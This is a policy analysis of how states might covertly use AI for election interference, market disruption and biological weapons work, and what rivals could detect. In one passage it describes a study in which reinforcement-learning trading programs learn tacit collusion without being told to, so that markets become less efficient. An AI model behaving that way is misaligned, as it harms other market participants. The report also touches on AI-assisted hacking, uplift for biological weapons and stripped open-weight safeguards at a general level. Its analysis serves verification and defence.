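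Romania's 2024 presidential election had far greater consequences, but there is little evidence about AI's role in it. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round on 24 November. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had organised thousands of social media accounts to promote him, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the result (Newsday, 2024). According to VSquare, the files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became more active two weeks before the vote, a further 797 accounts that had been largely inactive since 2016, and coordination through Telegram. Fox News reported that the intelligence services also alleged that one TikTok user had paid others more than $381,000 to promote Georgescu.

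People could have done all of this without AI. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* reports that the court cited the "nontransparent" use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. But the accounts, payments and coordination described in the files do not establish what AI contributed. The evidence of Russian direction is also disputed. Romania's general prosecutor blamed Russia in September 2025, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). An opinion article, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), had earlier dismissed the intelligence as bogus.

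US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters in the November 2026 American midterms, but the efforts appeared minimal overall, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Activity did not surge around election day, and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems. The research company Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles.

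Some operations may still be undiscovered. El Financiero's *Elecciones intermedias en EU* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a similar intelligence centre, arguing that they restricted free speech. With fewer people looking for covert operations, finding few during an election is weaker evidence that few took place.

### What can a rival observe?

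An influence operation has to reach the public, so it leaves more traces where people see its messages than in the data centre where AI generated them. Most of these traces show that somebody coordinated a campaign, but they are much less useful for showing that a government ordered it.

| Trace | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that become active or post together | One operator coordinates them | Who the operator is |
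| Websites that share hosting | They have a common owner | Who hired the owner |
| Payments to promoters | Somebody financed the campaign | Where the money came from |
| Reused text or translation mistakes | The material has a common source, perhaps in a particular language | Whether the writer works for a state, or is imitating one |
| Requests to an AI company, or leaked documents | The operator's institution and purpose | Whether the documents are genuine and the claims in them true |

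The monitoring company Cyabra identified about 19,300 fake or coordinated accounts in six midterm races but could not determine where the networks originated, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. Anthropic was able to link the French agency's sites to a single Claude account because they shared hosting, but it could not confirm who had commissioned the work and found no evidence that any government had directed it.

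The firmer attributions often relied on what operators revealed to the AI. Users in Iran repeatedly told Claude their institutions and roles. Anthropic linked another operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, partly because an instruction file listed senior officials as the work's intended recipients. A state can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already seen banned users move to open models. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent operators who were careless or depended on American companies.

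A rival government may also reject the evidence, because the records belong to private companies and outsiders can rarely examine all of them. Beijing would have little reason to accept an accusation based on logs that only an American company had seen. Before the midterms, its embassy in Washington told reporters that China opposes both political disinformation and the use of cybersecurity issues to smear it.

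### Where does persuasion become interference?

Even if two governments agreed on who had done what, they might disagree about whether it was wrong. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. Hacking a vote count is fairly easy to classify as coercion, but persuading a voter is harder to classify that way, even if the argument is false.

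Content alone does not determine whether a video counts as foreign interference. During the midterms, the campaign of the Texas Republican Ken Paxton released an AI-generated video of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible. This was a domestic advertisement from a known sponsor. If Russian operators had released the same video through a fake American account, many Americans would have called it foreign interference. They would have been objecting to the foreign sponsor and the concealment, since the video is equally false in both cases.

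Governments also have political reasons to define interference differently. One that controls its own media may regard foreign support for dissidents as interference, while the dissidents' supporters regard it as help for free speech. A government that broadcasts abroad will want to protect open propaganda, even if it condemns fake accounts. Officials within one country may also disagree about whether a monitoring programme counters foreign manipulation or censors speech, as the closure of the American monitoring units shows.

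An agreement could avoid some of these arguments by banning concealment instead of particular messages. The narrow clause suggested earlier would forbid state agencies from running accounts that pose as the other country's citizens. It would not cover a real American influencer paid by a ministry to repeat a false story, or a private agency working for an unnamed client. A broader ban on secretly paying for political messages would cover both, but a rival would have to trace the money back to the government.

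## How could a state secretly use AI to disrupt another country's markets?

A state disrupts a market if it makes prices jump, or stops payments or trading, for reasons unrelated to what the assets are worth. It could do this by spreading false information that frightens investors or bank customers, placing trades that distort prices, or breaking into banks, exchanges or payment systems. A false report can move share prices within seconds, whereas a covert campaign to influence voters may take months to have any effect.

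There is little public evidence that any state has covertly used AI to disrupt a market. States have robbed banks, and hoaxes and automated trading have caused sudden falls in prices, but the best-known cases don't involve a state using AI to try to destabilise a market. The concern rests mostly on what AI systems can do in tests and on how markets behaved during past hoaxes and accidents.

### False news

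On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.9 per cent, which briefly took some $136 billion off their market value. The agency denied the story and the index recovered within minutes. On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts spread a picture, probably made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

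Neither case is evidence of a state AI operation. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility for the 2013 message, but writing that one sentence did not require AI. No public evidence shows that a government made the Pentagon picture.

The $136 billion drop in market value reversed within ten minutes. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them, but anyone who held on lost nothing. Lasting damage would require a story that stayed plausible for longer, or a market that was already fragile.

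The one-sentence message moved the index about three times as far as the picture did. Two events can't establish a rule, but the difference suggests that a trusted source matters more than a convincing fake. As in an election campaign, AI makes false material easy to produce, but the attacker still needs a channel that investors believe and a claim that nobody can quickly refute.

False information could do more harm if it started a run on a bank. Depositors who expect others to withdraw their money are better off withdrawing first. Suppose a bank can raise only enough cash in a day to cover a quarter of its deposits. A customer who expects withdrawals to exceed that amount has reason to withdraw immediately, even if the bank's loans are sound. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed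 it the next day. That run began with true news about the bank's losses. A foreign state using false information would probably have to find a bank that people already doubted, and hope that the central bank did not lend it enough cash to survive.

AI could also change how depositors behave. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in November that widespread use of autonomous AI agents could make deposits and investments move faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If software moves customers' savings at the first bad report, a bank has less time to show that the report is false.

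### Trading that distorts prices

A state could also trade in another country's markets through companies that conceal its role. It could manipulate prices by spoofing, a well-known tactic in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel so that others see demand that doesn't exist. AI could help the state react faster and adapt to what other traders do, but the state would still need money, brokerage accounts and a willingness to take losses. Pushing a large market down for long would be expensive, because other traders would buy the shares that the state sold far below their value.

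Trading programs may learn to distort a market even if nobody asks them to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several traders in their model are reinforcement-learning programs, which try different actions and learn from the profits. Each has some information about what an asset is worth. Trading aggressively on this information earns a program more at once, but also pushes the price towards the asset's true value and leaves less profit for the others. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

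The programs reached this result in two ways. Where there was little random trading, they learned to treat a large price movement as a sign that one of them had traded too aggressively, and responded by trading aggressively themselves. Because aggressive trading set off this response, they all held back. Where there was a lot of random trading, they could not detect each other's behaviour from prices. But a program that tried an aggressive trade and lost money through bad luck tended to abandon the strategy, so it never learned that the strategy usually made money. Since all the programs learned in the same flawed way, they all traded too cautiously. In both cases the market became less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price, and prices reflected less of the traders' information.

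The simulations leave out most of what would matter in a state's attack. The programs are simple, train for a very long time in a market whose rules stay the same, and face neither a regulator nor a rival firm with a better program. They are also trained to make a profit, whereas a hostile state might accept a loss to cause damage. They gradually reduce market quality rather than cause a crash. Still, the result complicates an investigation, because similar trades from separate accounts don't prove that anyone coordinated them.

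A sudden crash is more likely if many trading systems react to the same signal. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian (2026) expects that future crashes may come less from coding errors and more from AI systems responding in parallel to the same information. An attacker might then be able to cause a crash just by supplying information that prompts these systems to sell.

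This danger seems limited for now. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that trading firms use their more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. According to Business Quarter, 46 per cent of respondents to a British survey of financial businesses published in October had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are putting AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to see how they behave together.

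### Breaking into the system

AI appears to help attackers most with intrusion, because it can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected users, could do this for every major operating system and web browser, even when used by non-experts, according to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026). The Bank of England cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to analyse a program, a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. The British government's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, also found that the latest models could complete attacks on simulated company networks that no earlier model had completed.

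Those networks were small and had nobody defending them, so the Bank of England cautions that the tests don't show that AI can reliably break into a well-defended institution without being noticed. The IMF adds that specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, because outsiders can't read it. An attacker also has to understand how a particular bank checks its payments. In 2016 hackers sent false instructions to move nearly $1 billion from the New York account of Bangladesh's central bank. Banks along the way stopped most of the transfers, but the hackers got away with $81 million. American prosecutors later charged a man they said worked for North Korea. If the prosecutors are right, this was a state operation, but its apparent purpose was theft and it took place before modern AI.

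Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they must then report and repair them. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. A bank then has to check which of its systems a flaw affects, test the repair and install it without interrupting its services. The Bank of England warns that a rushed repair can itself cause an outage. A state could therefore cause disruption without completing an attack, if banks feared one enough to make hurried changes.

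Defenders also have less time to fix flaws. In more than 70 per cent of cases in 2026, attackers used a flaw on or before the day it became public, up from about 20 per cent in 2018, according to a Ukrainian news report, LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026). Keeping the best models private may delay attackers only briefly. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models may trail the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months, and that users can often easily remove the open-weight models' safeguards.

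One successful intrusion could affect many banks if they rely on the same supplier. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a greater danger than new kinds of attack. In the worst of three Bank of England scenarios, attackers obtain powerful models quickly, unrepaired flaws accumulate, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement (the final exchange of money for assets). Nobody would know at first how bad the damage was, which could weaken confidence even in banks that the attackers did not attack.

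### How have financial authorities responded?

Financial authorities now treat cyberattacks as the most urgent way AI threatens markets. Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, wrote to the G20's finance ministers in August. His most immediate concern about advanced AI was its effect on cyber risk (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He wrote that this "could undermine market confidence system-wide" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

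In its October report on financial stability, the IMF listed a major cyberattack as a plausible trigger of near-term trouble, along with a fall in AI shares and a jump in government borrowing costs, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. In November, the Bank of England judged in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks more prominent.

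Most of the practical response is about recovery. In May the British authorities told firms to repair flaws faster, contain intrusions and prepare to restore services. That same month, the G7 group of rich democracies held an exercise that simulated a large attack on all its members at once, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 CROSS BORDER COORDINATION EXERCISE (CBCE)* (2026). G7 finance ministers agreed in October to hold further exercises on attacks that use AI, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. Bailey also wants banks to be able to rebuild critical systems and data on empty machines.

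These preparations help whether the culprit is a state, a criminal or a faulty update, so governments don't have to agree on who was responsible. They also reduce what a country loses if a rival breaks an agreement, so countries need less trust to make one. But they provide little evidence of what states are doing. LB.ua, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that South Korea's president had seen signs of AI use in attacks on banks. The outlet does not name a state, and a criminal gang could use the same tools.

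### What would market records show?

Exchanges and regulators can learn far more about a suspicious trade than election monitors can about a suspicious post. American regulators have a Consolidated Audit Trail that records orders, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and options. British and European rules require firms to report which person or algorithm made an investment decision. Records of investors' positions can show that somebody bet on a fall just before it happened. But regulators may have to ask a foreign broker who owns an account, and the broker may know only the name of a shell company.

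Even good records can take years to interpret. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. That September, regulators published a report that emphasised a clumsy but lawful sale of $4.1 billion of futures by an investment fund's automated program. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a private trader in London, with spoofing, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, though economists still dispute how much he contributed. Neither the sale nor the spoofing involved a foreign state.

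If a state used AI to crash another country's market and bet on the fall, it would look like an ordinary fraudster. If it didn't bet, investigators would have no profits to follow, and the crash might look like an accident. Order records show what an account did and sometimes which algorithm placed the orders, but not who wanted the market to fall. Investigators would learn more if they could match order records with records of AI use, which an agreement would have to make available. The useful evidence would mostly be in a bank's computer logs if the state had broken into the bank's systems, or in the accounts that spread the story if it had used false news.

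### Why might a state hold back?

A state that owns assets in another country's market would lose money if that market collapsed. If it held $500 billion there and prices fell by 10 per cent, it would lose $50 billion on paper. It could sell or insure its holdings first, but doing so on that scale would show up in position records and might alert other investors.

Governments have sometimes held back for reasons like these. In 2009, *The New York Times* reported that American officials had considered a cyberattack on Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but did not approve it, partly because they feared the damage would spread to other countries' banks. Henry Paulson, the American treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, wrote in his memoir that Chinese officials told him Russia had proposed that the two countries sell American mortgage bonds together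 to force Washington into a rescue. By his account, China, which held many of these bonds, declined. Russia denied making the proposal.

This restraint is weaker for a state that sanctions have already shut out of foreign markets, since it has less to lose. It is also weaker if the attack is small, because disabling one bank in a neighbouring country might cost even a large investor almost nothing.

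### A norm for financial data

In 2017 Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed that the G20 countries turn this shared interest into an explicit promise. Under their proposal, *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, states would commit not to alter the data or algorithms of financial institutions, or knowingly support anyone who did. They would also have to help stop such attacks that came from or passed through their territory.

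Altered data can harm a bank because banking depends on everyone trusting the records. Customers would know something was wrong if attackers shut the bank's computers down, but they may not notice if attackers quietly change balances. The bank may then copy the errors into its backups and no longer know what it owes to whom.

In March 2017, the G20's finance ministers warned that malicious use of information technology could endanger financial stability. They asked the Financial Stability Board to survey the existing rules but did not adopt the proposed ban. In 2020, Carnegie was still urging governments to strengthen such norms as part of a broader strategy for protecting the financial system.

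The proposed wording forbids an observable act, so a victim could look for breaches in its own records without inspecting the other side's data centres, though it would still have to show who changed the records. A state could also spy on a bank, spread a false story about it or sell its shares through a shell company without breaking the promise, because none of these changes the bank's data.

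## How could a state hide AI work on biological weapons?

Nearly every state has promised not to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has 189 members. They may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep such weapons, or help anyone else get them. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) describes this as a comprehensive prohibition, but whether it covers a particular activity depends on the activity's purpose.

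The Convention bans any biological agent or toxin whose kind or amount a state cannot justify by disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose. It does not list forbidden organisms, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous one to develop a vaccine against it. The ban applies whatever the agent's origin or method of production, so it already covers a weapon that AI helped to design. In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outlawing the use of AI to produce biological weapons, according to a Greek summary by Enikos of *New York Times* reporting. Such a rule could create new duties for companies, but it would add little to states' existing promises unless it came with new checks.

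The Biological Weapons Convention bans development but does not mention research or explain where research becomes development. Much of the design work that AI could do would fall near that line.

The Convention has no inspectors either. A member that suspects another can ask for a consultative meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The only formal complaint came from Russia in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate. Since 1986 members have also agreed to send each other annual reports on matters such as laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, but only slightly more than half do.

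### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped draft the Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. At about the time it signed, it greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that did some genuine pharmaceutical work. The programme as a whole employed up to 65,000 people at several hundred facilities.

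In 1979 a disease outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed roughly 65 to 100 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Investigators who visited in the early 1990s mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that military work was the cause.

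Other governments learned most about the programme from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the Convention. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Western governments knew. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites. David Kelly, a British specialist who took part, thought the arrangement had produced evidence of Soviet cheating from 1975 to 1991, but judged that it had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for the programme. In 2021 the US State Department still assessed that Russia had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

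The Soviet biological weapons programme was enormous and left extensive physical traces, but the government could deny it for almost two decades because many of its sites had a plausible civilian purpose.

### Why are there still no inspectors?

In 1991 the Convention's members set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group considered 21 measures, ranging from reviewing scientific publications and satellite images to interviewing staff, taking samples and leaving instruments at a site. It assessed, among other things, how well each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work and how it would affect commercial secrets. In 1993 VEREX concluded that some measures would strengthen the Convention and could, to varying degrees, raise confidence that members were complying with it.

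Members then spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol that would put such measures into law. The negotiators, known as the BWC Ad Hoc Group, put square brackets around disputed wording. Their draft rule on declaring facilities had brackets around the whole requirement, the 60-day deadline and the word "verification" (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). A year later, the draft still had brackets around the heading "Voluntary Visits" (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1998).

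In March 2001 the chairman tried to settle the remaining disputes with a 210-page draft. It would have created an organisation whose inspectors regularly visited declared sites and could investigate suspicious ones. The United States rejected it that July, saying it would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. Critics, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, said the decision undermined efforts against biological weapons.

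The Soviet case gives some support to both sides of the debate over inspections. Regular visits would have made cheating harder and riskier, because Biopreparat would have had to keep up its civilian cover in front of foreign specialists year after year. But the visits might not have exposed the programme, since Russia avoided giving a full account in the 1990s even while foreign specialists were visiting its sites.

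Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) largely set verification aside until 2022, when they created a Working Group to strengthen the Convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven topics in the group's mandate. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. In December 2025 members had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events (2025), an independent service that reports on the meetings. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Even the formal agreements would lapse if members failed to adopt the whole report.

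The unfinished part includes verification. At the August session, the United States questioned references to "legally binding" arrangements, and India wanted any system to apply equally to all members. A Dutch diplomat found wording that settled most of what a proposed new group on verification would discuss. He had kept it general to avoid prescribing too much to the experts, according to a United Nations transcript, and the chairman begged delegates not to add to it. Members also disagreed about controls on exports of biological materials and technology, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. The Initiative is an American non-profit that also works on biological threats.

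The report was still unfinished in early December 2026. The United Nations' *Session Program* lists the group's last session for 7–11 December, before a conference of all members in 2027. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 decision warned in August that the process "risks imploding" if members fail to agree. An agreement would create another group to discuss verification, but it would not provide any inspectors.

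### Vaccine, defence or weapon?

A team developing a vaccine has to grow a disease-causing organism, learn how it makes people ill and test whether the vaccine protects against it. A defence laboratory may also study how an enemy could use the organism, so doctors and soldiers can prepare. A weapons team needs some of the same knowledge, buildings and equipment. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish.

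Governments can find it hard to show that their work is defensive. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly worked on a copy of a Soviet bomb for spreading biological agents, to find out how dangerous it was. The Bush administration said the project was defensive and therefore lawful. Some legal scholars replied that the Biological Weapons Convention bans such munitions whatever the reason for building them, and that the United States should have included the work in its annual reports. Readers in Moscow or Beijing had little reason to accept the American explanation without seeing the project.

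AI records can also leave the purpose of biological research unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic published cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Anthropic tried to judge users' intentions by combining the technical content of their requests with facts about the users, such as their country, their institution's credibility and whether they were hiding their identity. In one case Claude supplied information because the research also had a legitimate use. Enikos reports that some of the requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories. But state laboratories also work on vaccines and disease surveillance, so the sender's identity does not show what the work was for.

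In the NTI article, Nathan Paxton argues that a state's intentions take shape in its long-term strategy rather than in the laboratory. He also worries that states could misread each other. If the United States tries to deny China access to the most powerful AI, China may grow more suspicious of American biology too.

### Does AI help novices?

People worry that AI could help two kinds of users develop biological weapons. One is a person or small group with little training who could not make a weapon without help. The other is a government that already employs specialists and wants to work faster or with less chance of discovery. Most public experiments concern novices.

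The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. They used safe materials to attempt practical tasks that represented part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

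The trial had only nine successes in all, so it is a weak guide to the size of any effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent range for the AI group's success rate from about one-fifth of the rate without AI to nearly three times that rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

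The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that models from mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. It does not measure what newer models can do, and someone who completed the sequence would still be far from having a usable weapon. It is even less informative about state experts, who already know how to do the tasks that most of the participants failed. AI might help them with different problems, such as choosing which of many experiments to try.

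Anthropic separates the dangers by the kind of weapon as well as the skill of the user. Its first threshold concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its second concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic protects its strongest models as though they had crossed the first threshold. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the second, but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a description that would fit many governments.

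These are a company's judgements about its own products, and outsiders can only partly check them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called this the first outside review of its kind. That report predates Mythos 5. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told *The New York Times* that today's chatbots have a "relatively limited" effect on biological risk. He thinks this could change as developers improve models made specifically for biology.

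### What could a state programme gain?

Those specialised models learn from DNA and other biological data instead of ordinary text. Samuel King and colleagues trained models on millions of natural genomes (the complete genetic instructions of an organism or virus) and used them to design new viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the results in August 2026. The team made and tested roughly 300 designs, of which 16 worked, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. Homeland Security News Wire also quotes an accompanying comment by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, who warn that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists without the governance to steer it safely.

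These viruses do not infect people, and doctors may one day use similar ones against bacterial infections. The experiment does not show that AI could design a human disease. The researchers also still depended on the laboratory, because most of the designs failed and they could only find out which ones worked through physical tests. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, a Ukrainian report based on *The Washington Post*, likewise cites experts who see a significant barrier between digital design and living systems.

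That barrier is lower for a state with good laboratories, and better designs could save it many failed experiments. The computing would be easy to hide, and a limit on large training runs would not cover it. Evo 2, a published genome model, has 40 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2 per cent of the illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ used earlier for large training runs. On the same assumptions as before, a state with 100,000 chips could train such a model with less than 0.2 per cent of its annual chip-hours. Running a finished model takes far less computing.

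AI could also help a state hide a weapons programme by reducing the number of people who know its real purpose. Pasechnik's defection suggests that insiders are among the greatest risks to a secret programme. As an invented example, suppose that each person who knows the purpose has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of telling a foreign government. The secret would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ten years if 1,000 people knew it, and about an 82 per cent chance if 100 did. However, nobody has shown that AI could replace nine-tenths of such a team.

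A government might also not want these weapons at all. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, argues that they are unpredictable, hard to deploy and liable to infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He also thinks that calls for AI-specific agreements are premature and that governments should amend existing treaties where AI worsens an old danger. The drawbacks he lists are a good reason to expect few states to use biological weapons, but a weaker reason to expect none to build them. The Soviet Union faced the same difficulties and still employed tens of thousands of people to work on them.

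### What would still leave traces?

To turn a computer design into a biological weapon, a state needs laboratories, biological materials, specialists and tests. Eventually it also needs somewhere to produce and store the weapon, and a way to deliver it. The later steps are harder to explain as medical work, and a munition has almost no peaceful explanation.

Orders for synthetic DNA are one of the earliest points at which digital work becomes physical. Many companies that make DNA check each order against potentially dangerous sequences. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign potentially harmful proteins, without making any of them. The screening programs missed some of the redesigned versions. Before publishing the study, the researchers privately warned the companies and helped them fix the programs. The fixed programs caught many more,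 though not all. Enikos reports that in June 2026 scientists and AI executives called in an open letter for stricter checks on DNA synthesis.

Screening DNA orders is most useful against private buyers. A government may be able to make DNA in its own laboratories, so finding no suspicious orders at commercial suppliers would provide little reassurance about it.

Satellite images can reveal a new laboratory with unusual security, but not what its staff are doing. Inspectors could ask why a vaccine plant has equipment that none of its declared products require, or why its scientists have stopped publishing. These clues justify further questions, but a government that treats them as proof can make a serious mistake. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, partly on the basis of a soil sample. It never produced convincing public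 evidence that the factory had made such weapons.

An outbreak is poor evidence to wait for, because people are already ill by then and its cause may remain disputed. Investigators could explain the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak because they eventually had the victims' locations, weather records and a Russian admission. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump has nevertheless blamed it on "reckless experiments overseas".

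### Could AI verify the Convention?

In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ...". The promise surprised biological weapons specialists. The United States had opposed a verification protocol since 2001. Fluegel (2025), who quotes the promise in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the Convention's members to use the political opening and spend less time analysing the details of the proposal.

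Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to *A very thin gruel indeed*, a January 2026 article on the disarmament website The Trench. NTI welcomed the idea and had already applied machine learning to nuclear non-proliferation. In August 2026 the UN research institute UNIDIR (2026) and the Convention's small support office held two discussions on how technical tools might support the treaty and how members might get lasting scientific advice. Meanwhile, UNN reports that the White House biosecurity team had shrunk from about 30 specialists under Joe Biden to a handful of people, some part-time or on loan.

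An AI system could still help by translating members' annual reports and comparing them with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, which human analysts have too little time to review in full. It might detect that a laboratory has doubled in size without appearing in a declaration, or that a declared vaccine plant has never sold a vaccine. Several of VEREX's 21 measures involve this sort of comparison, and AI would make them cheaper.

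False alarms would be common because nearly all biological work is lawful. Suppose that five of 10,000 laboratories secretly work on weapons. A system that catches 80 per cent of the guilty laboratories and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent ones would miss one weapons laboratory and produce about 204 alarms, of which four would be real. An accusation based on an alarm alone would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The system would still be valuable for choosing where to send inspectors, since it would cut the number of visits from 10,000 to about 200, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

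It would be hard to measure how well an AI system could detect secret biological weapons programmes. Developers usually train and test such systems on many known examples, but few secret programmes have been confirmed, and the best-documented ones date from before modern biotechnology. A new programme might look nothing like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat. The system would also depend on what governments chose to reveal, and nearly half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention don't send their annual reports. It could find contradictions in the data, but it would miss a laboratory that left none. It also couldn't tell whether a scientist was preparing a vaccine or a weapon if both required the same equipment.

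The hardest part of Trump's promise may be making the system one that "everyone can trust." If an American company built it, the Chinese government would wonder whether it flagged Chinese laboratories more readily than American ones or passed their data to American intelligence. Member states could reduce this worry by testing the system on fictional cases, publishing its methods and letting each state run its own copy on the same data. They would still need people to examine the alarms and visit the sites, under rules like those that protect legitimate secrets during chemical weapons inspections.

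## What can be detected from outside a state's data centres?

A large AI training run needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, so it is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine plant. Another state can look for the chips and the electricity use without asking permission, by satellite or by intercepting communications, for example. Arms control specialists call these methods national technical means, and treaties sometimes protect them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

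*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check an AI agreement, sorted by how much cooperation each one needs. A state can use five of them on its own: remote sensing (chiefly by satellite), energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three more require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two require changes to the chips so that they report their location or any forbidden use.

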